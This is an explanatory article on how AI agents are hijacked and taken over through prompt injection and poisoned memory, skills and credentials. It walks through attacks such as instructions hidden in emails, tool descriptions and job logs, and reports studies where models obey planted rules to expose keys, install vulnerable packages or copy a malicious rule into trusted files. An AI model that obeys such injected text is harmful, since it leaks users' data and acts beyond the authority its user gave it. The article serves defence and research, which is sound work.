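# Hijacking of AI agents and takeover of their data, tools and skills

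## What an AI agent stores and controls

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by calling tools. A tool is an action the software performs in response to the model's output, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a program. To be useful, an agent needs access to its user's accounts and machines, and many also keep notes from one session to the next.

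Hijacking an agent means making it act outside the task its user or operator gave it. A takeover is a hijack that gives the attacker continuing use of the agent's memory, credentials, tools or skills.

Three products recur in the evidence on takeovers. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that read a project's files, run commands and edit code.

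### One task, from request to memory

Suppose a developer, Ana, has connected an assistant to her mailbox and her company's code. She tells it that a customer has reported an error on the invoice page, and asks it to fix the error and draft a reply. The steps in this example follow the way real agents work.

Before the user's message reaches the model, the harness puts it into a much longer text called the prompt. The harness is the software around the model that loads its context, runs its tools and stores its state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts ahead of the user's message: instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do with files and the network, any further instructions that the user keeps on file, and a note on the current folder. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model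 should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

Memory, the information an agent stores in one session and loads in later ones, enters at the same point. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the model writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index load at the start of every session. Ana's assistant therefore loads a note that she likes short replies when it starts in the morning.

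A skill is a stored procedure, in text or code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Ana's team has one for releasing a fix, which lists the tests to run and the colleague who must approve. Claude Code's harness gives the model a list of available skills, and the model loads the full text of one when it looks relevant. Some agents also write their own skills. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) cites Voyager, a 2023 research agent that accumulated skills as code. A skill that an agent records from its own experience is called a learned skill.

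According to Bolin, the model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In Ana's case, the first call searches the mailbox and returns the customer's email, whose full text is now in the prompt. Later calls open the faulty file, edit it and run the tests. The cycle stops when the model writes a message to Ana instead of requesting another tool, which may be after hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

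Tool calls use credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove an identity or grant access. The mail server checks a token, which the harness can attach to the request without showing it to the model. That token usually gives access to the whole mailbox. It carries the agent's standing authority, which is everything its account is permitted to do. The bug report justifies only a smaller set of actions, called the task authority.

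Harnesses differ in how carefully they keep credentials away from the text that the model handles. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* advises users to treat the agent's working folder as private memory. OpenClaw stores login tokens, keys and session transcripts elsewhere, so a backup of the folder does not include the keys, though the harness can still use them. Credentials do not always stay where developers put them. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads agent security work at OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, warns in his slides that agents often reuse credentials found in their context, their memory or a tool's response, even when nobody meant to pass them on (Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*).

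Some harnesses also place a check between the model's request and the action. Claude Code can ask the user to approve an action. In its "auto mode", now the default in interactive terminal sessions, a separate classifier model reviews most actions instead of the user. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. These servers commonly connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data and services. Ana's mailbox might well be connected this way.

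Once the tests pass, the assistant drafts the reply and writes to memory that a rounding rule caused the error and that Ana wants customers addressed by first name. Under OpenClaw's template instructions, the agent records preferences as directives, keeps decisions and open matters in its memory files, and leaves out secrets unless the user asks to include them. Storing a preference as a directive is convenient, but the note then comes back in a later session worded as an instruction. One of the files that OpenClaw loads into the model's context holds both operating instructions and "memory".

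None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. Agents instead "remember by writing", in the words of Xu and colleagues, who compare the stored text to a diary that helps only when its owner consults it. The harness feeds this text back into the prompt, so an edit to a file can permanently change an agent's behaviour.

When Ana closes the session, the agent loses the contents of its context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at one time. Most of everything else the agent stores and controls stays in place.

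| Part | In Ana's assistant | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Her request, the customer's email, code, test results | Emptied, though the harness may keep a transcript and reload it if she resumes |
| Memory | Her preferences, the rounding rule | Kept, and loaded again |
| Credentials | Mailbox token, key to the code repository | Valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
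| Tools | Mail search, file editing, test runner | Still connected |
| Skills | The team's release procedure | Still installed |

### Instructions and data in one stream

The customer's email and Ana's request reach the model in a single prompt. Ana has the authority to give instructions and the customer does not, but nothing in the model enforces the difference.

The problem looks similar to SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no equivalent fix. His reason is that a model predicts the next token (a word or piece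 of a word) from all the text so far, and that computation has no separate categories for instructions and data. The role labels in a Codex prompt do not create this separation. Developers can train a model to favour the higher roles, but this is a learned tendency that only makes the model less likely to obey a stranger's email.

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction although its author has no authority to instruct it. It takes two forms, which Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, distinguish by the attacker's relation to the victim:

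- In direct prompt injection the attacker is the person using the application, who types text meant to override the rules its operator set. This form appeared in September 2022.
- In indirect prompt injection, which followed in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker puts the text in a web page, document or email that the application later retrieves, and one such page can affect every user whose application reads it.

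Images and audio can also carry injected instructions. Indirect injection matters more for an assistant like Ana's, because anyone who knows her email address can put text in front of the model. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a case in which hidden instructions in a stranger's email direct the user's agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them.

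People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its training or its operator's instructions would make it refuse. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as separate steps and point out that an attacker may not need to jailbreak the model. Forwarding an email is an ordinary request, and a model that would do it for Ana has no general reason to refuse the same request from an attacker.

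David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its powers for them. The Frontier Model Forum seems more hopeful about at least one design, CaMeL, which converts the user's request into restricted code, tracks where each piece of data came from, and enforces security rules when the code runs. The Forum says this provides deterministic guarantees, whereas a classifier that tries to spot attacks provides probabilistic protection.

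The two views conflict less than they seem to, because David C's pessimism is about the model and CaMeL's guarantees come from software outside it, where he also tells designers to put safeguards. On either view, the harm an injection can do depends heavily on what the agent can reach. The Forum notes that an injection that does little in a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools could expose data or change systems if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

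### From first compromise to takeover

Suppose that one of the emails in Ana's inbox does carry an injection. What follows can stop at any of three stages.

The first compromise happens when the attacker's text enters the model's context. It may have no effect, because the model may ignore the text or refuse to act on it.

If the model does act on it, the attacker has hijacked the session. The assistant might forward Ana's messages to a stranger while it works on the invoice page. The harm can be permanent, since nobody can recall a forwarded message, but the attacker controls the agent only until the session ends.

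A takeover requires something that outlasts the session, such as a planted note in memory, a copied credential or an altered skill. The attacker can then benefit from later sessions that don't involve the original email. An agent with a corrupted memory may keep acting on it, in the Forum's words, "long after the original source is gone". According to Xu and colleagues, a passing injection can carry over into later sessions when untrusted content has a direct path to a persistent write. An assistant that automatically saves notes from whatever it reads may offer that path, but saving nothing from the email prevents it from carrying over through memory.

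Takeover, and whatever makes it possible, is the subject here. The first compromise and the hijacked session matter as the usual way in.

Brodt and colleagues divide the same course of events more finely, into seven steps: initial access, privilege escalation (jailbreaking), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. They argue that the single label "prompt injection" hides a shift from temporary effects to lasting ones, and they propose the name "promptware" for attacks that behave like malware. They reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents. Their abstract reports at least twenty-one attacks that went through four or more steps, and their introduction reports at least fifteen such attacks against production systems. Neither figure is a count of takeovers, because an attack can go through four steps without achieving persistence, and they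 note that attackers may skip or merge steps.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks on agents and released code, data or other materials. Most of that evidence concerns attacks on the model's reasoning, memory or tools, usually with a single agent. Threats that persist or develop over long periods received less coverage. This finding applies only to the studies selected for the review, so it may understate what other groups have tested.

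### What NIST and OWASP mean by hijacking

The word "hijacking" has no settled meaning in this field. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical blog from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes agent hijacking as a form of indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent is likely to read, and the agent then does something harmful that its user never intended. About a year later, CAISI treated "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms. This usage excludes direct prompt injection.

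CAISI tested agent hijacking with AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: office work, travel, Slack and banking. In each trial, an agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. The trial counts as a hijack if the agent completes the attacker's task. The attack success rate is the share of trials that end in a hijack.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The strongest attack that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts. The model is long out of date and these percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but there is still good reason to adapt attacks to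 the model and repeat them in tests.

The measure also doesn't cover whether an attacker keeps control after a takeover. One of the tasks CAISI added was to download and run an untrusted program, which could give an attacker lasting control of the user's computer, but the trial counts as a successful attack as soon as the agent runs the program.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. The list has separate entries for Agent Goal Hijack and for Memory and Context Poisoning. Sotiropoulos's slides describe the first as an agent being steered towards someone else's objectives, and the second as poisoned context or memory steering its future behaviour. The names were still changing a month after the launch, and one of his slides calls the first entry "Agent Behavior Hijack".

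The OWASP division comes closer to separating a hijacked session from a takeover, but not exactly, because its memory entry also covers the context window, which empties when a session ends. Memory poisoning in the narrower sense means placing false facts or unauthorised instructions in an agent's memory, and it is only one route to a takeover. Other routes fall under OWASP's entries for identity and privilege abuse, which covers credentials, and for the supply chain, which covers poisoned tools and other outside components.

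## How agent takeover differs from account or system compromise

Before Ana had an assistant, an attacker who wanted lasting access to her mailbox would probably have stolen her login or infected her computer. Security teams have decades of practice defending against both.

### Stolen accounts and infected machines

An attacker can sometimes take over an account without a password by copying the user's session cookie. The cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives the browser after the user signs in. It identifies the session, so the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. If the attacker presents the cookie from another computer, the website will treat them as the user. Security writers call this session hijacking, but it differs from hijacking an agent's session because the attacker uses the account directly, without an agent.

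Infecting a machine means getting malicious code to run on it. The code has whatever permissions the operating system grants it, and it can often restart when the machine does. Attackers also combine infection with account takeover. In a campaign that Google first detected in late 2019, they infected YouTube creators' computers with malware that copied browser cookies, then used the cookies to take over the creators' channels. Google said in October 2021 that it had restored about 4,000 accounts.

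Account and system compromise both tend to leave signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a program that nobody meant to install. The standard remedy for a compromised account is to end all sessions and change the password. For a compromised system, it is to remove the malicious code.

An AI system can play a part in a conventional compromise without anyone taking it over. On 31 May 2026 Meta discovered that outsiders were using an AI-assisted support tool to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska attributes the problem to a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address provided belonged to the account. The system therefore sent reset links to the attackers, who could log in to accounts without two-factor authentication. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts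 hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that 20,225 people were potentially affected. The true number may be lower, because Meta's count may include accounts that only their owners had accessed.

Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the outstanding links, and made the affected users authenticate again and reset their passwords. These steps could end the attackers' access because it depended on a login. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) argues that the same weakness will look different in agents that take payments and edit customer records. Such an agent would refund the wrong party or alter a record, which it had permission to do "for whoever asked". A password reset would not reverse the refund, and the attacker may never have had a password.

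### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that kept statistics on which language features people used. To let the compiler save these statistics in its own directory, Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there, including the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

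Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until the compiler received its extra permission. One obvious fix, banning debugging output from that directory, would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Another, protecting only the billing file, would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

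Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

Nobody at Tymshare lost a password and no malicious code ran, and the same is true when an email redirects Ana's assistant. Researchers differ on whether to call her case a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for an agent that gives its user something the user has no permission to see. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salary and gets it because the agent can read the personnel database. Ana may read all of her own mail, so her case falls outside this definition. *Delegation Without Trust*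 (2026) includes her case because it applies the term whenever injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. It lists token theft as a separate threat because the thief replays the token from somewhere else.

*Silent Egress* (2026) points out another difference. In the traditional case, it is unclear which principal (a person or organisation whose authority counts) the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is unclear what the principal wanted. This limits how much Hardy's answer can help Ana. If she gave her assistant a capability for her mailbox, the assistant could use it to find the customer's email, but also to forward her messages to a stranger. To prevent the forwarding, the capability would have to cover only what her request requires.

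### From project A to project B

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) examines this gap between what an account permits and what the task requires in high-performance computing (HPC), where researchers share a cluster of machines and submit jobs to a scheduler. Agents have begun to monitor these jobs and diagnose the ones that fail. Li calls an agent hijacked when something it reads leads it beyond the task the user set, even though the account's permissions and the agent's tool settings allow every step. The attacker needs no stolen credential or administrator rights.

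In Li's example, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The researcher also belongs to project B and may submit jobs to several parts of the cluster. The agent has to read the failed job's log, where someone has planted instructions. It follows them and reads project B's files or launches an unrelated job. The operating system lets the agent open the files because the researcher has permission to read them, and the scheduler likewise accepts the new job. The operating system's and scheduler's records may contain only permitted activity by a legitimate user.

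The agent has stayed within its standing authority, which covers both projects, but has exceeded its task authority, which covers a debugging job in one of them. Li reviews the controls that HPC centres already use and finds that none detects this difference. Login systems identify the user, file permissions determine what the account may open, and quotas track its computing time. A log of the agent's actions doesn't show whether an action followed from the researcher's request or from the planted text. Monitoring of outgoing data may also miss a leak, because an agent routinely sends text to its model provider and those requests can carry the protected data.

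The attacker only has to influence something the agent reads. Li lists scientific files, job output, tool descriptions, shared storage and messages from other agents as possible routes. Text in shared storage can remain there until a later agent opens it, so the attacker and the victim don't have to be active at the same time.

Li's paper is a position paper, so it tests no agents or models and reports no attack success rates. A benchmark, TaskBound, is under development and will pair each task with an explicit policy and an automatic check for violations. It follows AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks and 629 security tests involve no scheduler or shared scientific storage. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) does report an HPC test, though of a product from Metere's own company. In that test, 16 agents attempted 24 job launches in response to planted instructions, and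 the product blocked all 24 while allowing 108 legitimate launches.

Outside HPC, researchers have demonstrated almost exactly Li's example on a working product. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes their attack on Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. An attacker with access to one project hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change. When a developer asked an AI assistant to review the change, the assistant fetched confidential wiki pages from a project the attacker could not open and posted them where the attacker could read them. Every action used the developer's permissions and appeared legitimate.

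This was a demonstration, not an attack on a real company, and Microsoft has acknowledged the problem. Its server had a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. It covered wiki pages and build pipelines but not descriptions of code changes. According to Underhill, the researchers think spotlighting makes such attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

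### Why standing authority exceeds task authority

Well before agents used them, accounts had far more permissions than they needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated procedures that build and test code) had more privileges than necessary.

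Agents can add to the problem by choosing powerful tools when weaker ones would do. The same paper cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents did this in more than 30% of cases. This can happen without an attacker, but if an attacker does inject text, the agent is already using the more powerful tool when the text arrives.

Computer scientists have recommended since at least 1975 that each task should run with only the privileges it needs. But *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. Organisations assigned them by role instead and accepted that employees would have more than a given task required. An agent's task arrives as text that software can process, so it is feasible to work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the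 task. If the agent receives only the credentials for that task, an attacker cannot make it misuse any others, however they word the injection.

Those permissions are hard to work out. *SkillScope* (2026) shows that the same skill can perform the same action legitimately for one task and without justification for another, so a fixed list of permissions for each skill is inadequate. The paper treats an action as excessive if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task can be completed without it. This test seems easy to apply to Ana's bug report, but scientific work is often exploratory, and Li leaves open how a researcher could specify the limits of a task whose next step depends on the last result.

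### Four kinds of compromise compared

The table compares two conventional compromises with the hijacked session and one form of takeover, an agent with poisoned memory. It describes typical cases, in which the attacker has not yet used one kind of access to gain another.

| | Stolen account | Infected machine | Hijacked session | Agent with poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must hold | A password or session token | Code running on the machine | No access to the account, only a way to put text in front of the agent | The same, plus a route from that text into memory |
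| What access checks establish | The credential is valid | The code runs under an account with permission | The user, the agent's credential and each action are all valid | The same, in every later session |
| What the logs show | Logins, perhaps from a new device or place | Perhaps an unfamiliar program or connection | Ordinary tool calls, with the injected text only if the harness keeps the prompt | Ordinary tool calls, with the original injection in an older transcript, if anywhere |
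| How long control lasts | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it | Until someone removes the code | Until the session ends | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry |
| What a password change achieves | Usually locks the attacker out, if it also ends open sessions | Little, since the code can capture the new password | At most, interrupts the agent by cancelling its token | Leaves the memory as it was |

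The last row matters most to someone in Ana's position. Suppose she notices an odd reply in her sent mail and changes her password. If her mail service also cancels the assistant's token, the assistant stops working until she reconnects it, and then the harness loads the same memory into the next session, including the planted note. If the service leaves the token valid, the password change doesn't affect the assistant. Finding and removing the note is a separate part of the clean-up after a takeover.

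A virus scan may not help her either. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports on June 2026 guidance about attackers who alter the description of a tool that an agent uses. Microsoft (2026) explains that an approved agent mistakes the altered description for its owner's instruction and sends out sensitive information in what looks like a normal tool call. No malicious code runs, so a scanner that searches for malicious programs has nothing to find.

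Real attacks can also move from one column to another. If a hijacked agent hands over its stored keys, the attacker can use the account directly. If it runs an untrusted program, as in CAISI's test, the attacker has an infected machine. An attacker may need neither and just keep using the agent's tools and resources.

### Is agent takeover new?

CAISI calls agent hijacking "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", which affects any system that fails to separate trusted instructions from outside data. An opinion piece in SC Media similarly argues that when Microsoft patched a prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, it closed one path for leaking data but did not fix the underlying problem, which Hardy had described 38 years earlier.

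Memory poisoning also has a precedent in stored cross-site scripting. In this attack, someone saves text on a website, perhaps as a comment, and later visitors' browsers run it as code. The attacker doesn't have to be present when this happens, and changing a visitor's password doesn't remove the comment. So the password row of the table does not by itself show that agent takeover is new.

If takeover is a combination of excess permission and stored injection, ordinary engineering should be able to limit it. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents and found some of this engineering missing: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but none, by default, checks the details of each call against a policy and blocks calls that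 fail. An agent with a refund tool can therefore pass along whatever amount and recipient the model produces, unless the developer adds a check or the payment service has its own.

Models often produce calls they should not. In a companion test of 27 models, twelve cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful attacks, and rates varied widely between models. Mellafe Zuvic then put a conventional policy check, called ScopeGate, between the model and its tools. A second model tried for 40 rounds to get past the check, and was given the reason for each refusal. The second model proposed 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. The test was small, but it supports the view that developers can contain much of the harm without making the model harder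 to fool.

Those who take the opposing view accept most of this. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) state that none of the individual security principles involved is new. They argue that existing mechanisms do not deal with the combination found in agents, where an unpredictable planner acts for several parties, discovers tools as it goes, works from loosely worded requests and reads untrusted content while deciding what to do. They also argue that a valid token does not establish that the agent has authority for a particular request, so they want a new authorization decision at every tool call.

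The agent's discretion also makes its behaviour harder to check in advance. Someone could in principle have examined every place where Hardy's compiler wrote a file, though he says that even then it was not clear what to change. Ana's assistant chooses its actions based on the text it reads, so nobody can list them all beforehand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that confused deputies are not specific to AI, but that language-model agents are particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. David C likewise contrasts language models with classical confused deputies, which developers can fix.

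He passes on a simple rule for limiting the harm, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule would protect Ana, since a customer has no right to read her other mail or edit her company's code. It would also stop the assistant from fixing the bug in the session where it read the customer's email. She could give the two jobs to separate agents, but the one that edits the code would still need some account of what the customer reported.

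Agent takeover differs most from older attacks in detection and removal. A website can prevent cross-site scripting by making browsers display a comment as plain text, whatever it contains. A harness can't do the same for memory, because the model has to be able to act on what the notes mean. Filters that look for known phrases also do badly because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A false note naming Ana's accountant looks just like a true one, and only someone who knows the accountant would notice. By then the agent may have repeated it in other notes, so deleting the original may not be enough.

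Checking tool calls does not solve all of this either. ScopeGate does not constrain the text that an agent returns to its user, so a false fact from memory could still reach Ana in an answer. Logs could help, but only if they link each action to its task and to the text that prompted it. Li points out that investigators cannot reconstruct what a task was meant to do unless the agent or its harness recorded it at the time.

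Some of these difficulties also arise with human employees. A con artist who persuades an employee to issue a refund leaves a record of valid logins and permitted actions, and the employee may believe the story for months. An agent is in one respect easier to correct than an employee, because its owner can read its memory files and restore an earlier copy.

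## Lasting control through an agent's memory

A note planted in Ana's assistant helps an attacker only when the assistant reads it again. How often that happens depends largely on the kind of memory the note is stored in.

### Kinds of memory

Four kinds are common, and many agents use more than one:

- Some files load at the start of every session, whatever the task. Claude Code and Codex both load a project's instruction file this way.
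- Other files enter the prompt only if the model decides to read them. Ana's instruction file might mention a list of preferred software libraries, which her assistant opens when it needs to write code.
- A searchable store is a database of separate entries. Before a task, the memory software looks for entries close in meaning to the user's request and adds the best matches to the prompt.
- A summary or rolling history carries recent work forward. When it reaches a size limit, the software condenses it or drops the oldest part.

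An instruction in a file that always loads will reach every session. One in a searchable store has no effect until a request resembles it. One in a rolling history eventually drops out unless something renews it.

The memory software may also change the text it stores. Some systems keep a session word for word, while others extract facts from it, merge them with older entries or link them to related ones. A planted instruction can therefore survive intact, in paraphrase or in fragments, or it can be lost.

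### How a one-session hijack becomes lasting

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes memory use as a cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Before a session, the software retrieves stored text and puts it in front of the user's request. The agent then does the task. Afterwards, the software writes to memory some version of the session record, which includes what the tools returned.

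An email that the agent read is part of that record. If the agent writes the email's instructions into its memory, they can return in a later session with nothing to show that a stranger wrote them. Yang, Bullwinkel and their co-authors give the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might obey and leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might store the instruction as a preference and apply it to every invoice from then on.

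The email can poison the agent's memory even if the agent doesn't obey it in the first session. If the software saves everything automatically, it could store the email's instructions even when the agent only summarises the email.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also likens an instruction in memory to stored cross-site scripting. It compares an ordinary injected email to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a website returns malicious code in its response to one request and only that visit is affected.

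The comparison is limited because a browser runs stored code every time it loads the page, while a model may read a planted instruction and ignore, refuse or delete it. Whether the text stays in memory is therefore a separate question from whether the agent acts on it, and the answers can differ a lot.

### What happens to text already in a trusted file

Gadgil and colleagues measured both. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes on coding and personal finance, and a small code library. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

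They then planted rules to serve three attacker goals. A rule in the coding instructions, which load automatically, was meant to steal credentials by making new programs expose the user's private key. A rule in a file of library preferences was meant to cause unauthorised tool use by making the agent install an old software package with known vulnerabilities. A rule in a file about the agent's general behaviour was meant to promote a brand by making the agent recommend a particular credit card.

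In the simplest test, the agent received an ordinary task, such as adding an algorithm to the library or advising on everyday spending. An attack counted as successful if the agent followed the planted rule. In a longer test, the agent did such a task, then an unrelated one that gave it a chance to tidy its files, then another task like the first. The persistence rate is the share of these sequences in which the planted rule was still in the files at the end.

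Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate in one session, then the persistence rate over three sessions. Each rate comes from ten trials.

| Model | Credential theft | Unauthorised tool use | Brand promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 10%, 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 100% | 90%, 100% | 0%, 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 40%, 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0%, 20% | 80%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

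The columns are not directly comparable, because each goal came with its own file as well as its own rule.

The stronger models were safer only when the harm was obvious. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never exposed the key, but they usually installed the vulnerable package, probably because a request for a specific version looks like a normal project requirement. Opus 4.7 refused in only one trial, when it noticed that the version had known flaws.

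GPT-5.2's 0% for the same goal is misleading. Although the model did not run the installation itself, it accepted the instruction, copied it into the main instruction file, which loads in every session, and told the user to install the package.

The brand rule was the least harmful and the hardest to tell from a real preference. GPT-5.5 followed it every time, while the Claude models mostly didn't. In the examples that Gadgil and colleagues print, the Claude models' responses note that the rule contradicts a brand neutrality policy elsewhere in the workspace. If a user's files contained no such policy, the models would have less evidence against the rule. Gadgil and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of a refusal may not be its real cause.

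### Why Opus 4.7 refused the rule but kept it

The credential theft attack had 0% success and 100% persistence against Opus 4.7, which recognised the rule as unsafe and did not follow it, but left it in the file. It did much the same with the brand rule. It called the rule a likely prompt injection, recommended deleting the lines and asked the user whether it should. The file containing the brand rule also told the agent never to ask permission for routine updates, so Opus 4.7 was more careful with the user's files than its instructions required.

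That caution is reasonable, since a model that deletes instructions on its own judgement may sometimes delete a legitimate one. But a user who misses the warning remains exposed. A later session may use a weaker model, for example if the user nears a spending limit and switches to a cheaper one. Haiku 4.5 followed the same rule in 80% of single sessions, though Gadgil and colleagues did not test switching from a stronger model to a weaker one between sessions.

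The Codex models usually replaced the credential rule with a security rule of their own, so the credential rule persisted in none of the GPT-5.2 sequences and only 20% of the GPT-5.5 ones.

Results from ten trials can vary considerably by chance. If the true success rate were 31%, all ten trials would still fail about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% exact confidence interval for 0 out of 10 runs from 0% to about 31%. Likewise, 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true persistence rate as low as 69%. The repeated tests illustrate this variation. With the same setup, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 80% of the single sessions but in only 60% of the first sessions of the longer test.

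Across all session designs, Opus 4.7 faced the credential rule in 70 sessions and never followed it, so its true rate of following the rule in that workspace is probably well below 31%. All 70 sessions used the same rule, however, and a different wording might have worked better.

### Repeating and combining planted rules

A planted rule can also have effects outside memory that make the rule more effective later. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the credential test, the attack's success rate against Haiku 4.5 rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. By then the library already contained a file with the harmful code, which cleaning the memory would not have removed. They think the file's presence made the model less suspicious of adding more such code.

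For the package, repetition instead lowered the rates for both Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 from 80% to 10%. Haiku 4.5's rate fell because the package was already installed, so the model had no reason to install it again. A low rate in the last session therefore doesn't mean that the model had become more resistant.

The order of attacks also seemed to matter. When the package rule came first, Opus 4.7 followed it in 70% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 50%. When it came after the credential rule, neither model followed it. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that seeing an obviously malicious rule made the models warier of the next one. If so, an attacker with a subtle goal would do better to avoid combining it with a crude one. Averaged over all the mixed sequences, Opus 4.7 had the lowest attack success rate (18.3%) and the highest persistence rate (93.3%).

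### How outside text gets into memory

Gadgil and colleagues wrote the rules into the files directly. In early experiments, they had tried to get agents to add the rules by having them read untrusted content and save it to the files. This rarely worked, even though the workspace rules encouraged the agent to save anything useful. The researchers think agents treat these files as more privileged than outside text. They did not measure a success rate for these attempts.

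Other studies report that outside attackers can write to an agent's memory nearly every time they try. These studies differ mostly in what the attacker can write and whether the agent can decline to save it.

The best-known early attack, MINJA, dates from March 2025. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that many users share one agent and one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user whose requests leave misleading records in that memory. When a victim later asks a similar question, the agent retrieves these records as examples of how to answer. In one test, a medical agent was asked about one patient and looked up a different patient's data.

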